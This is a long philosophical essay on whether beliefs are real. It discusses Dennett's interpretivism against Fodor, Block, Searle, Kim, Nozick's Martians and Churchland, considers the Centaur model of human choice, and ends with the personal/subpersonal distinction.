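Fodor's challenge to anyone who denies that beliefs match states inside the head is often put as a question: if belief talk isn't true, why does it work? Horowitz, in *Posłajko on Belief Similarities and Belief Causation*, discusses a version of this argument whose three premises are that folk psychology is extremely good at prediction, that it posits beliefs, and that whatever an extremely successful theory posits is real.

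Dennett accepts that something inside us explains why we can predict behaviour from beliefs and desires, but denies that it must have the same structure as the pattern it produces. He illustrates this by comparing two programs that print dots. The first made his noisy bar code by drawing perfect bars and then adding errors. This is roughly how Fodor sees behaviour, with clean inner beliefs partly hidden by slips and distractions. The second produced a similar pattern without ever drawing bars. It scattered black dots around five evenly spaced positions, so that black shaded gradually into white, then repeatedly picked three dots in a vertical line at random and gave all three the majority's colour.

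Suppose 80 per cent of the dots in a column are black. Three dots picked at random will have a black majority about 90 per cent of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896). If only 20 per cent are black, this happens about 10 per cent of the time. Taking the majority colour therefore makes dark columns darker and pale columns paler, until the frame seems to have sharp edges, though nobody specified them. A careful observer could still tell the two kinds of frame apart, because the second program puts some edges a column or so out of place, but it may be sensible to describe both as bar code.

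Dennett thinks that language makes beliefs more definite in a similar way. A woman's expectations about the weather may vary in degree and from moment to moment, but when she speaks she has to choose between "it will rain" and "it might rain". Churchland, who agrees with Dennett here, compares a spoken sentence to a one-dimensional projection of a solid with four or five dimensions.

This explains why beliefs look more definite than the processes behind them, but not why people's actions make sense given their beliefs. Dennett explains the latter by selection for good design. Evolution and learning tend to keep behavior that serves a creature well, so a creature can come to follow a wise rule that isn't written anywhere inside it, in the same way that birds' wings obey the principles of aerodynamics. Fodor and Lepore asked why we may read reasons into natural selection if we may not read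 them into erosion. Dennett replies that biologists already do so when they say that an eagle's wings are for flying, and that nobody ever had these reasons. Selection also differs from erosion in that birds with better wings leave more offspring with similar wings, whereas erosion does not copy the valleys that drain best.

Michael (2015), in *The intentional stance and cultural learning*, uses childhood learning to help explain why the intentional stance is reliable. Young children treat adults as having beliefs and desires, which helps them learn from those adults and become more like them. This in turn makes the children easier for other people to interpret. Michael says this feedback loop is only part of the explanation, which seems right, because adults must already be fairly predictable before children can learn from them this way. He also suggests that the loop ties our words for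 beliefs to real processes in the brain, even if what we say about those processes is false. In the same way, people who wrongly thought water was an element were still talking about water.

None of this refutes Fodor, who could be right about how brains happen to work, but it undermines the inference from successful prediction to matching states inside the head. Posłajko adds evidence from Annemarie Kalis, who draws on anthropological work to argue that people in some cultures predict each other perfectly well without attributing inner causes.

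### Inner states without content

Horowitz thinks the success of belief talk is evidence for inner states with a logical structure, but not for the content Fodor hoped they had. He holds, with philosophers of science such as Philip Kitcher, that a theory's success supports only the parts that do the explaining. When we say a woman believes that if it rains the picnic is off, we attribute to her a kind of attitude, a content, and a logical structure, "if P then Q". Horowitz argues that the structure is enough to explain why our predictions succeed. If a state with this structure and another with the structure "P" together produce a third with the structure "Q", she will reason as we predict, even if P and Q are not about anything. He concludes that the inner states are real and cause behaviour, but that nothing in the world has content.

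He does not think brain chemistry could replace these structures. People stop taxis by waving, whistling or stepping into the road, and no physical description covers all of these and nothing else.

But logical structure alone predicts too little. "If I take the umbrella, I will stay dry" and "if I take the saucepan, I can make soup" both have the form "if P then Q". To predict which object the woman will pick up, we need to know which of her inner states are connected with umbrellas. Horowitz could add these connections without calling them content, since he rejects theories that reduce content to the role a state plays. An interpretivist can accept the same connections and say they make it true that she believes the umbrella will keep her dry. Horowitz is therefore right that nobody has contentful states only if content is something more than these connections.

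### Block's table of replies

In 1981 the American philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could hold a typed conversation for an hour. Its programmers have written down every sensible conversation of that length. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and types the next line. When the judge answers, the machine looks for a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on. Block's argument was about intelligence:

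1. Whatever the judge types, the machine replies as sensibly as a person would.
2. It does this only by looking up lines that somebody else wrote.
3. Something that only looks up lines in this way is not intelligent.
4. Therefore being able to reply sensibly to anything is not enough for intelligence, and it matters how the replies come about.

The argument applies equally to belief. We could predict the machine's replies by treating it as believing that Paris is the capital of France, but it seems to have no opinion about France.

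Dennett replies that a machine like this would be impossibly large. Suppose the judge types only a hundred words and has ten sensible choices for each. That allows 10¹⁰⁰ different sequences, and the machine's table needs a reply for every one, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Anything small enough to exist that can converse like this must therefore store less, for example by using one piece of information in many different replies. Language models, for instance, are far too small to contain such a table. So in practice a good conversation is strong evidence of the kind of inner organisation we expect in a believer.

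Block replies that the machine only needs to be possible in principle. This is a fair reply to anyone who defines a believer as anything the intentional stance predicts well, because a definition has to cover imaginary cases. Dennett's point about size shows that we will never meet such a machine, so we can safely rely on behaviour when we judge whether other people have beliefs.

An interpretivist can do better by asking what happens if someone changes an entry in the table. The machine has a separate entry for every way a conversation can arrive at the capital of France. If we change one entry to "Lyon", every other entry still leads to "Paris". When a person changes her mind about a capital, all her answers change, and so does the train ticket she buys. The table's replies are consistent only because the programmers made them so, and the beliefs that explain this consistency are therefore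 the programmers'. Jonathan Bennett's unity condition says that talk of beliefs should unify episodes that have no other common explanation. It supports the same conclusion if we apply it to how a thing works as well as to what it does.

### Peacocke's remote-controlled body

In 1983 the British philosopher Christopher Peacocke described a human body that has no working mind of its own and is controlled by radio from a computer on Mars. The computer uses a lookup table, a vast but finite list of what a typical person would do given any past history and any present stimulation. The body walks and talks like anybody else. An observer who took the intentional stance towards it would predict its behaviour as well as she predicts her neighbours', but it seems wrong to say that the body believes anything.

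The distance does not explain why this seems wrong. In a 1978 story, Dennett imagined that surgeons had removed his brain and kept it in a tank, where it controlled his body by radio. The story raises puzzles about where he is, but he plainly still has beliefs. So it matters what controls the body. If it is a person's brain, the beliefs are that person's, but if it is a table like Block's, all the earlier points about the table apply.

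Peacocke's example does show that the observer could be mistaken about which thing she is interpreting. She is predicting the behaviour of the body together with the computer, since the body alone would collapse if the signal failed. While the link works, she cannot learn this from the body's movements and has to look inside.

### Searle on genuine and as-if intentionality

The philosopher John Searle accused Dennett and others of confusing having a mind with behaving as if one had. He compared three remarks about thirst, which he treats as a desire to drink. Someone who says she is thirsty after drinking nothing all day really is thirsty. A gardener may say that his lawn is thirsty, but it only behaves in some ways as if it were. The French sentence *j'ai soif* means that the speaker is thirsty, but only because French speakers use it that way. Searle calls the person's intentionality intrinsic,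 the lawn's "as-if" and the sentence's derived. He argues that if we give up the distinction between intrinsic and as-if intentionality, everything will turn out to have a mind, since even water running downhill behaves as if it were looking for the easiest route.

Dennett can exclude the water as he excludes the lectern, because crediting it with a goal predicts nothing new. Searle's distinction matters more for cases such as a robot that behaves exactly as a person does.

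Dennett denies that anyone has intrinsic intentionality in Searle's sense. In an essay published in 1987, he describes a drinks machine built to accept American quarters. After it is moved to Panama, people use it for quarter-balboas, which it cannot tell from quarters. The machine is unchanged and goes into the same inner state as before, but that state now registers a quarter-balboa, and if someone puts in an American quarter, the machine makes a mistake. Searle would agree that the machine has only derived intentionality. Dennett thinks people differ from it only in complexity and in where their functions come from, since natural selection does for people what the owners do for the machine.

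Searle distinguishes a person from the robot by appealing to consciousness and to the biology of the brain. To answer the appeal to consciousness, Dennett imagines a zagnet, which is chemically and physically indistinguishable from a magnet and behaves exactly like one, but is not a magnet. Nobody takes zagnets seriously, and he sees no better reason to believe in a perfect physical copy of a person that lacks consciousness. His slogan is "Once you've explained everything that happens, you've explained everything." But this argument doesn't settle whether the robot has beliefs, because the robot is not a physical copy of anyone, and Searle can say that it lacks whatever in the brain produces a mind. He would then have to explain what that is. Until someone does, his distinction implies that a perfect imitation might have no beliefs, but gives us no way to find out whether it does.

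### Can a pattern make anything happen?

Dennett argues that beliefs can be patterns and still cause things. Several people who read a draft of *Real Patterns* thought he was denying this, and he replied in a footnote about a restaurant with a "Free Lunch" sign in its window. The sign will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, because more people in New York will read it and come to believe that lunch is free. Changing its colour or lettering makes less difference than changing what it means to the people passing. Dennett concludes that anyone who finds a predictive pattern of this kind has found a causal power.

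A falling barometer predicts a storm without causing it, so predicting behavior from beliefs does not by itself show that beliefs cause behavior. But Dennett also says that we must be able to test the difference a belief makes by manipulating variables. The barometer fails this test because pushing its needle down does not bring on rain. Beliefs pass because, if we leave the sign alone and tell half the passers-by that the offer ended yesterday, fewer of that half will go in.

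Jaegwon Kim, a Korean-American philosopher, once complained to Dennett that he gives nice examples instead of the theory that accounts for them. Kim's own exclusion argument is the hardest test for this one. It goes roughly as follows:

1. A belief depends on physical states but is not identical with any of them.
2. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
3. An event does not have two separate sufficient causes, except in unusual cases such as two assassins firing at once.
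4. A woman's walking into the restaurant is a physical event, so it has a sufficient physical cause in her brain and body.
5. Her walking in is not like the two assassins, so her belief that lunch is free does not cause it.

Dennett's experiment does not answer this directly, because nobody can change what the woman believes without changing her brain. Kim can accept all the results and say that her brain caused her to go in. The usual reply is that her going in depends on her belief and not on the exact state of her neurons. Her neurons could have been in any of countless slightly different states and she would still have gone in, but if she had not believed that lunch was free, she would have walked past. Philosophers who think a cause is something that makes this kind of difference can reject step 3. Kim thinks that a cause has to produce its effect, and that dependence is not enough.

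Kim's standard seems to threaten more than beliefs, since the same reasoning would imply that price rises and droughts have no effects. He replied that a whole object can have powers its parts lack, as a ten-kilogram table does, whereas a belief competes as a cause with the physical properties of the brain it depends on. Even on his view, though, a pattern can causally explain something in a modest sense. Horowitz describes a proposal by Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit that a property can be causally relevant without producing an effect itself, if its presence ensures that something else will produce it. For example, a sealed flask cracks because the water in it is boiling, although particular molecules break the glass. Similarly, the woman's belief ensures that some neural process will take her through the door.

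Posłajko has another objection, which he thinks works even if causes are difference-makers. What someone believes depends partly on her past, including how she acquired her concepts. Someone with a different past could be in the same inner state and act in the same way, but have a belief with a different content. New evidence can change the inner state but not the past, so Posłajko concludes that the inner state, rather than the belief, makes the difference to how she acts. Horowitz replies that we may say that the inner state is the belief, and that we identify it partly by its history. Davidson used sunburn to make a similar point. A burn counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it, but it is still a state of the skin and can keep someone awake. Horowitz thinks that no fact decides between his description and Posłajko's, so the choice is one of terminology.

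### Kozak's argument from rationality

In *Why Should We Be Realists About Beliefs?*, Kozak argues that if beliefs caused nothing, norms of rationality could not guide us. He discusses a task devised by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards, each with a number on one side and a colour on the other, show 3, 8, blue and red. To check that every card with an even number is blue on the other side, people need to turn over the 8 and the red card, since an even number behind the red would break the rule. Fewer than 10 per cent of people got it right in the original study, but some did, and people can learn the logic involved.

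Kozak models his argument on Quine and Putnam's argument that numbers exist because we should accept whatever our best scientific theories cannot do without. He claims that theories of reasoning cannot do without beliefs. Suppose someone believes that if *p* then *q*, believes that *q* is false, accepts the rule that *p* must then be false, and so comes to believe that *p* is false. Unless we allow supernatural influences, the beliefs she began with must be causally connected to the one she ended with. Her beliefs must also keep the same content over time, or there would be no fact about whether she followed the rule.

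Posłajko replies that a norm can apply to people without causing what they do. We can judge someone's grammar by the rules of standard English even if she never decided to follow them. On his account, people pick up ways of reasoning unconsciously, others criticise the results, and their reasoning may then improve, again unconsciously. He admits that his account may have a serious drawback, since it denies that anyone can adopt a norm of reasoning on purpose. A student who learns why the red card matters, and then solves a new version of the puzzle, certainly seems to have adopted one on purpose.

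An interpretivist need not accept that consequence, because Kozak's argument requires less than it first appears to. Machcewicz-Grad and Tarnowski describe him as defending beliefs as inner representations, but Kozak says his argument does not depend on a language of thought and that a dispositional view would do. He even counts Dennett among the realists, and suggests that a belief may be like a score of 10 on the Apgar scale, which doctors use to assess newborn babies. The score sums up several measurements and corresponds to no single organ. Kozak also moves quickly from a causal connection between the student's earlier and later states to the claim that her beliefs, as such, are causes. Kim would accept the connection and attribute it to her neurons. So Kozak gives us a reason to want beliefs to make a difference without explaining how they could.

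### What we might find inside

A moderate interpretivist does not ask for an inner state that corresponds to each belief, but can allow that it matters how a person's behaviour comes about. We credit her with a belief partly because of what she would do in situations that never arise, and what is inside her determines what she would do. Some discoveries would therefore count against her having beliefs, however normal she seemed:

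- **A script.** Her movements follow a schedule fixed in advance, and have suited her circumstances only by luck. Had it rained on a different day, she would still have opened her umbrella on the scheduled one.
- **A receiver.** Something elsewhere controls her body, and any beliefs we have attributed to her belong to the controller or to the whole arrangement.
- **A table.** Each thing she does has its own separate entry, so that nothing she learns or forgets changes more than one response unless somebody has written the other changes in too.

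A smaller discovery about what happens inside a person's head could count against her having a particular belief. If whatever makes her say that a bridge is safe had no connection with whatever controls whether she walks across it, we would have reason to doubt that she believes it is safe.

We have no reason to expect the three larger discoveries in ordinary people. The table would not fit in a skull, and a script could not cover every unexpected event in a lifetime. Other discoveries would not show that a person lacks beliefs. Neuroscientists might find that what a woman knows about Paris is spread over much of her brain, or that her brain stores it quite differently from her sister's. They might find nothing in either brain with the structure of a sentence, as Churchland expects. That last finding would refute Fodor's theory, but the sisters would still share the belief that Paris is the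 capital of France.

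## Whether a perfect physical predictor would make beliefs dispensable

Scientists could also cast doubt on whether beliefs are real by predicting people's behavior so well that nobody needed to mention what they believe. Robert Nozick raised an extreme version of this worry with Dennett, in which the predictions come from particle physics instead of neuroscience.

### Nozick's Martians

As Dennett tells it in *True Believers*, beings from Mars arrive who understand us as thoroughly as an engineer understands a thermostat. Where we see brokers and sell orders on Wall Street, they see clouds of particles. They calculate days ahead which ink marks will appear on the paper tape that records the closing Dow Jones average, and they never attribute a belief to anyone. The objection runs as follows:

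1. The Martians can predict everything people do without attributing beliefs to them.
2. So only those who cannot do the physics need beliefs to predict people.
3. If a perfect physicist does not need something for prediction, it is not real, but at most a convenience for limited minds.
4. So beliefs are not real.

The first premise is hard to satisfy, even though Dennett sets aside quantum uncertainty. To predict the ink marks with certainty two days ahead, the Martians would have to know the state of everything within two light-days of New York, because radiation from that far away could arrive in time to affect the outcome. Two light-days is more than ten times the distance to Neptune. But the objection only requires that such a calculation be possible in principle.

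The argument depends mainly on the third premise, that whatever a perfect predictor can do without is unreal. This would rule out far more than beliefs, since the Martians don't need rivers, kidneys or the stock exchange either. In the Game of Life, one rule is enough to predict every cell perfectly, but there are still gliders. The premise also doesn't follow from Quine and Putnam's argument that numbers are real because science can't do without them, though the resemblance may make it seem plausible. Even if everything indispensable is real, some dispensable things could be real too.

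Dennett denies that a lectern has beliefs because the intentional stance predicts nothing new about it. But the Martians would learn nothing new about people from the stance either, since they can already predict people's behavior from physics. He therefore has to find something in people that a Martian could miss and that a lectern lacks.

### What the Martians would miss

Suppose the Martians watch a stockbroker decide to order 500 shares of General Motors. They predict every movement of his fingers as he dials and every vibration of his vocal cords as he speaks. Dennett replies that they could still miss that he, or someone else, might have placed the order with countless other movements and had the same effect on the market. He compares the order to a spark plug, because nobody understands an engine without realising that various devices would work in the same socket.

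This shows that the Martians have missed something about markets, but not yet that they have missed beliefs, because an order that a broker places by mistake or that a trading program places has the same effect. Dennett gets closer to beliefs when he adds that what people do next sometimes depends on whether they believe a certain thing, and not on their other similarities or differences. One broker may hear on the telephone that a company is about to announce record profits, another may read it in Spanish, and a third may work it out from the number of lorries at the factory gate. The belief they share explains why all three buy.

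Dennett then imagines a prediction contest in which a Martian and an Earthling watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone in her kitchen. She repeats that her husband is coming home within the hour with his boss, and asks him to pick up some wine and drive carefully. From these thirty or so words, the Earthling predicts that a car will stop on the drive and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle in a paper bag. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating, among much else, that the car will slow at a junction five miles away and so avoid a collision. He cannot see how the Earthling knew that the driver who got out at the wine shop would get back in.

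The Earthling can ignore the junction because the husband will deal with whatever happens there, for example by taking another road if one is closed. Dennett says that such patterns persist despite physical disturbances that might as well be random. He contrasts them with fate in a story by Somerset Maugham, in which a servant flees Baghdad to escape Death and rides to Samarra, where Death expects to meet him. The servant's fate is the same whatever he does, whereas the wine arrives because of what the husband does.

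A member of Dennett's audience in Oxford objected that if the Martian included the Earthling in his calculations, he would have predicted her prediction too, and so would not be surprised by it. Dennett answers that her words would appear in the Martian's results one at a time, as on a Ouija board. The Martian would know what she was going to say, but not how someone with no access to nearly all the relevant events had managed to say something true.

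The contest shows a regularity that the Martian's method misses, but it does not by itself show that the regularity involves beliefs. We can predict that a marble dropped into a bowl will end up at the bottom without calculating its path, and a marble has no beliefs or desires. In Mrs Gardner's case, though, the prediction depends on what her words mean. If she had said "beer" instead of "wine", a tiny change in sound, the bag would contain beer. If she had said everything in French to a husband who speaks French, the sounds would have been very different, but the bag would still contain wine. To state this regularity, we have to mention what her husband thinks she is asking for.

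Dennett's third reply starts from what he calls a serious flaw in his own story, which is that a Martian who bets with the Earthling already treats her as wanting to win. He suggests a repair, in which she learns to speak Martian by X-ray and passes as a Martian, but he thinks the flaw is instructive. If the Martians observe, theorise, predict and communicate, they must see themselves as intentional systems, so they have the concept of belief even if they never apply it to us. They can study their own bodies as physical objects, but they must also treat themselves as thinkers. Dennett allows that there might be marvellous beings who don't observe, theorise, predict or communicate, but he can't see what would lead us to call them intelligent.

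This reply is weak against Churchland. He would say it assumes that predicting something involves having beliefs about it, just as the charge of self-refutation assumed that asserting something involves having beliefs. Perhaps the Martians can describe their predicting better without mentioning beliefs. The reply is stronger against Nozick's objection, which assumes that the Martians know things and reason about them. Physics describes the Martians as completely as it describes us, so if they are still thinkers, having a complete physical description cannot disqualify us from being thinkers too.

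### Calculating what would have happened

The Martians in Dennett's first two replies calculate only what actually happens. We can just as easily imagine Martians who also calculate what would have happened if the broker had dialled with his left hand, if a colleague had placed the order, or if the husband had found the road closed. They would know that the market would respond the same way however the order was placed, and that the wine would arrive by any of many routes. They seem to know everything we know about the broker, and to lack only a short way of saying it.

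But a Martian who says that the market responds in the same way to all those movements has to put them in one class, and they share no physical property that defines it. If he sorts movements by whether they place an order, he has found the same pattern and given it another name. If he never sorts them, he can answer any question about particles, but he can't tell us what the broker would have done if he had believed the company was bankrupt, because the Martian doesn't know which arrangements of particles we are asking about.

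An opponent can reply that only people who already talk about beliefs care about that question. The two sides now agree about every particle and every prediction, but they still disagree about whether a short description describes something real if some minds never need it. Dennett's printed dots suggest that it does, since frame D contains five bars even if a Martian with unlimited memory has no use for a shorter description of it. Someone like Kim, who thinks that a real cause must have causal powers of its own, will want more than this, but would have the same reason to want it without the Martian example.

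Ladyman and Ross's entry rule supports the same conclusion. Under this rule, only a more economical pattern can make another redundant, and tracking every particle is far less economical than attributing beliefs. The Martians' method therefore doesn't make beliefs redundant, however accurate it is, though a method that predicted as much with less work could.

### Churchland's forecast

Paul Churchland expects human neuroscientists to find such a rival. Patricia Churchland makes a modest version of the forecast in *Can Neurobiology Teach us Anything about Consciousness?*. She says that she and Paul Churchland have argued that revision of notions such as belief and desire is "most probable", and she calls this an empirical hypothesis that already has some support. One of her examples of revision is sleep, which researchers divided into stages after finding important differences in the brain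 between them, without concluding that people don't sleep. If belief is revised in the same way, we will have several kinds of belief where we thought there was one.

Paul Churchland makes a bolder forecast. In his 1981 paper, he imagines people learning the new science and using it to describe one another. He also imagines implants that let brains exchange signals directly, so that the members of a hockey team could coordinate like the two halves of a single brain.

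Dennett can reply that predicting from beliefs takes less effort, the same advantage that let Jones compete with Brown. To predict whether the husband will bring wine, a neuroscientist would have to examine his brain and probably the shopkeeper's too. The Earthling needs only a short telephone call, and she can make the prediction in her head, without equipment, about a man she has never met.

The intentional stance also lets us build one prediction on another. Dennett imagines the US Secretary of State announcing that he is a paid agent of the KGB. Nobody would have foreseen this, but anyone can predict much of what follows. The President will consult the Cabinet and relieve him of his duties during an investigation, reporters will write about it, editors will comment on the stories, and readers will send in letters. Dennett thinks no imaginable practical extension of physics or biology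 could predict this sequence. He thinks the intentional stance is powerful because it is neutral about detail. We can predict that readers will write angry letters without knowing which readers will write or what words they will use.

The effort needed to use a pattern can change, however. If Churchland's implants worked and children grew up with them, the new pattern might be both more accurate and easier to use. By Dennett's criterion the old one would still be there, just as the bars Jones sees are still there after Brown finds something better. But by Ladyman and Ross's rule it could become redundant, and people might stop using it. So neuroscience could in principle make beliefs dispensable, but it would have to be about as quick and easy to use as everyday talk about what people think and want, as well as more accurate.

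### Centaur

A computer model called Centaur already predicts people's choices in many psychology experiments better than psychologists' theories do. Binz, Akata and colleagues (*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, 2025) made it by further training Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B on 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 participants in 160 experiments, all transcribed into ordinary language. In a typical record, one lottery offers four points with a probability of 80 per cent, another offers three points for certain, and the participant chooses the second.

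The researchers tested Centaur on participants whose choices were not in its training data, and scored it by the probability it gave to each choice a participant made. Its average score is equivalent to a probability of about 64 per cent, against about 57 per cent for models that psychologists had designed for particular kinds of experiment. Those models included a version of prospect theory, an influential account of how people weigh gains, losses and risks. Centaur did better in all but one of the experiments where the researchers could compare them. It also did better in an experiment that used a story about magic carpets, when its training data had a similar story about spaceships but not this one.

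Some of this success may have little to do with how people think about the tasks. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that much of Centaur's advantage comes from regularities in the order of people's choices. Centaur beat the specialised models even without task descriptions, but did worse than them on other tasks when Xie and Zhu removed the earlier choices. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, examined the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. When they deleted the instructions, or replaced them with an instruction to always choose J, Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four. When they left only the sequence of keys pressed, it beat them on two.

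Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and does not truly understand the instructions, though it did better with the original text. The instruction to choose J is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the record still showed participants pressing other keys, and anyone trying to predict them would have been right to disregard the instruction. The result with bare key presses is stronger evidence.

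Other critics doubt that Centaur resembles a human mind. O'Grady (2025) reported complaints that it recalls too many digits and has superhuman reaction times. Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, argue that successful prediction is not explanation. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, call Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour "sans cognition". Serious theories of memory rule out, for example, memories that become easier to recall as time passes, but Centaur's training method could fit a model to data from people whose memories worked that way.

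Centaur also needs a lot of information to predict people. The training added about 105 million adjustable numbers to Llama, which take about 1.7 billion bits to store at 16 bits each. Because Centaur predicts better than the specialised models, it saves about 0.19 bits per choice. It would have to predict about nine billion choices, more than 800 times as many as the data set contains, to save as many bits as the added numbers take up. This estimate is rough. The added numbers would probably fit in fewer bits, but the estimate also leaves out the 70 billion numbers in Llama itself.

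Even if Centaur needed less computation and behaved more like a human, it would not show that people have no beliefs or desires. It does not predict behaviour from particles, as a Martian would. The records it learned from often include the participant's goal, the information she was given and the option she chose, so they already describe her as an agent. The models it outpredicted were specialised theories of choice, and the researchers did not compare it with a friend who knows what the participant likes. Weather programs trained on past data now outpredict many that solve the equations of the atmosphere, but this has not led anyone to conclude that storms do not exist.

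But better prediction can show that a theory misdescribes what people do. In one experiment, participants chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. Binz and colleagues asked another language model to explain the choices. Its explanation was that people count the positive ratings and consult the most reliable expert only to break a tie. The researchers found that in the choices Centaur predicted well and this rule did not, participants had sided with a more reliable expert against the majority.

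The researchers therefore replaced the rule with a weighted average of the two considerations. On a measure of fit where lower is better, the first rule scored 181.7, Centaur 72.5 and the new rule 71.7. The new rule fits in one sentence and did as well as Centaur, and it describes how much people trust different experts when they want the better product.

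## Explaining persons and explaining brains

The rule about expert ratings describes people who want the better product. It does not mention neurons, although each participant's choice also had causes in her nervous system. Dennett named these two ways of explaining behaviour in his first book, *Content and Consciousness* (1969). At the personal level, we explain what someone does by what she feels, believes and wants, and at the subpersonal level, by the workings of her brain and nerves. Some philosophers think that the personal level is autonomous, meaning that nothing we learn about the subpersonal level could replace personal-level explanations.

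In Dennett's example, a person touches a hot stove and pulls her hand away. We can say that she is in pain, that she knows where it hurts and that this made her react. Dennett thinks we can't explain any more by talking about the person, because she just knows where the pain is, without working it out. We can go on to describe the nerves between her fingers and her brain, but we are then no longer talking about pain. Hornsby (2000), in *Personal and sub-personal*, traces this idea to Gilbert Ryle and Ludwig Wittgenstein, who both thought that philosophers tend to ask questions about persons and then look for the answers in inner machinery.

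The stove is an awkward example for anyone who wants to keep the levels of explanation apart. The first jerk of the hand is a spinal reflex that usually begins before the person feels any pain. So she did not jerk her hand away because it hurt, though the pain may well explain why she then holds her hand under the cold tap. A defender of autonomy can reply that a reflex is not an action, so nobody should have explained it at the personal level. But most people would not know that this movement was a reflex if physiologists had not studied it.

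### Davidson's anomalous monism

Davidson gave a general argument that the mental does not reduce to the physical in "Mental Events" (1970). It starts from three claims that seem to conflict:

- Some mental events cause physical events, as when a decision to stand up makes someone's legs move.
- Whenever one event causes another, a strict law covers the pair, meaning a law without exceptions.
- No strict law connects mental events, described as mental, with physical events.

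Davidson held that mental events cause physical ones, that strict laws cover causes and their effects, and that no strict law applies to mental events described as mental. He reconciled these claims by pointing out that a law covers events only under some description. If a decision to walk causes someone's legs to move, a strict law must cover both events, but it cannot mention decisions. The decision must therefore have a physical description as well, which makes it a physical event. Davidson called this view anomalous monism. It is monism because every mental event that interacts with physical ones is itself physical, and anomalous because there are no strict laws about the mental as such.

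His defence of the third claim relies on the principle of charity. Suppose neuroscientists find a certain brain state in everyone they test who believes it is raining, and propose a law that the state and the belief always go together. They then meet a man who is in that state but says it is dry, leaves his coat at home and waters the garden. An interpreter trying to make the best overall sense of him will conclude that he does not believe it is raining. If she follows the proposed law instead, she has stopped using the ordinary concept of belief, because she no longer requires a person's beliefs to fit with the rest of what they think and do.

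Davidson's argument is a good reason to doubt that anyone could derive a person's beliefs from her brain states by exceptionless laws. But geologists have no such laws either. Rivers wear away the outer banks of their bends unless somebody has lined the banks with concrete, and nobody concludes that physics can't explain rivers. Churchland could even accept the whole argument, since he already complains that beliefs fit badly with the rest of science. Davidson gives a reason not to expect a reduction, but he needs a further reason to keep the concept of belief.

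### Hornsby and McDowell on reasons

John McDowell and Jennifer Hornsby distinguish explaining persons from explaining brains by the way reasons explain. Drayson's *The personal/subpersonal distinction* describes how they drew on the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, who separated a "space of reasons" from a "space of causes". In McDowell's view, we understand what someone thinks or does when it is "revealed to be, or to approximate to being" as it rationally ought to be. An explanation in physics shows only that an event is an instance of what generally happens.

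Hornsby gives the example of a passenger who gets on a bus because she thinks it goes to Westminster. If the passenger had thought differently, she would have got on another bus. For Hornsby, this example shows thought making a difference to what happens and leaves no mystery about how it does so. She contrasts people with gases. Physicists can explain the pressure of a gas and then explain it again by the motion of its molecules, and both explanations are impersonal. But if we turn from the passenger to her neurons, we are no longer considering anyone who could have a reason to go to Westminster.

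She supports this with a problem for Descartes, who thought that the soul moves the body by moving a gland in the brain:

1. The soul can move only the gland directly, so it must move the hand indirectly.
2. A rational being can move something indirectly only if it knows how to affect it through something else.
3. A soul does not know how a gland has to move in order to raise a hand.
4. So we cannot understand how the soul raises the hand.

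Hornsby argues that replacing the soul with a piece of the brain does not help explain how a person moves her hand, because a piece of the brain does not know how to do this either. In her view, only a person can move her hand when she wants to, and the answer to how she does it is "She just can".

Hornsby admits that physicalists never meant to attribute a person's abilities to parts of the brain. Her argument does show that no part of a brain is an agent. But no single player is a football match either, and a match still consists of what the players do. Hornsby needs a separate argument that a person's raising her hand does not consist of what her parts do, and the problem with Descartes does not provide one.

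Davidson and Hornsby also disagree about what the autonomy of these explanations implies. Davidson identifies each mental event with a physical one, while Hornsby and McDowell reject such identities.

### The pattern at its own level

Interpretivists can defend the personal level without treating reasons as a unique kind of explanation. They can argue that movements with little in common physically may all serve one purpose, which is what the Martian missed about the stockbroker. A neuroscientist who described each movement separately would miss this too, because the pattern is visible only at the level of the whole person.

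This defence claims less than Hornsby's, because gliders are also visible only at their own scale, yet anyone who knows the rule of the Game of Life can explain why they move. An interpretivist can therefore let neuroscientists give a second explanation of everything a person does, and explain why the pattern in that person's behaviour holds and when it will break down.

Hornsby objects that Dennett gave up the distinction he had introduced between the personal and subpersonal levels of explanation. By 1978 he was taking the intentional stance towards people, parts of their brains and chess computers alike, so the personal level no longer had its own style of explanation. She says that her word processor behaves as if it believed she wanted a capital letter after every full stop, but a person really believes things. Dennett can reply, as he did about the thermostat, that the difference is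 enormous but is still a difference of degree.

### How the levels connect

If both kinds of explanation are true of the same person, they must fit together somehow. Philosophers call this the interface problem, and José Luis Bermúdez made it central to his 2005 introduction to the philosophy of psychology. *Personal and Subpersonal Explanation* (2026) lists three of his models. Autonomists treat the two kinds as independent. Functionalists explain what a person can do by the jobs her parts perform. On the co-evolutionary model, discoveries at each level can lead people to revise explanations at the other.

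Drayson (2012), in *The uses and abuses of the personal/subpersonal distinction*, argues that the distinction is between kinds of explanation, not kinds of thing. We can explain why a window broke by citing the stone that hit it, and why it shattered into long splinters by describing the structure of the glass. Drayson calls the first explanation horizontal, because it follows a sequence of events, and the second vertical, because it goes from a thing to its parts. Similarly, a man's beliefs explain why he rang a certain number, while a theory of memory explains how he could hold the number in mind.

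A psychological theory may say that one part of the brain stores sounds and another decides what to attend to. Critics called describing parts of the brain this way a fallacy, since a part need not have the properties of the whole, just as the atoms in water are not wet. They also feared an endless regress, in which a little person inside the head needs another little person inside his own head. Dennett answered that some parts of the brain do behave rather like people who guess or decide, and that psychologists can break each one down into simpler parts until only mechanical ones remain.

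A personal explanation and a subpersonal one could both refer to a single state, because different explanations can describe the same thing. A coin can be a payment in one explanation and a piece of metal in another. *The Personal/Subpersonal Distinction Revisited* (2023) likewise recommends a "thin" distinction that does not settle how the two levels are related. If Drayson is right, Hornsby cannot use the difference between the explanations to show that beliefs are not states of the brain. Drayson's distinction does not support Fodor either, because it leaves open whether psychologists will find any state that corresponds to a particular belief.

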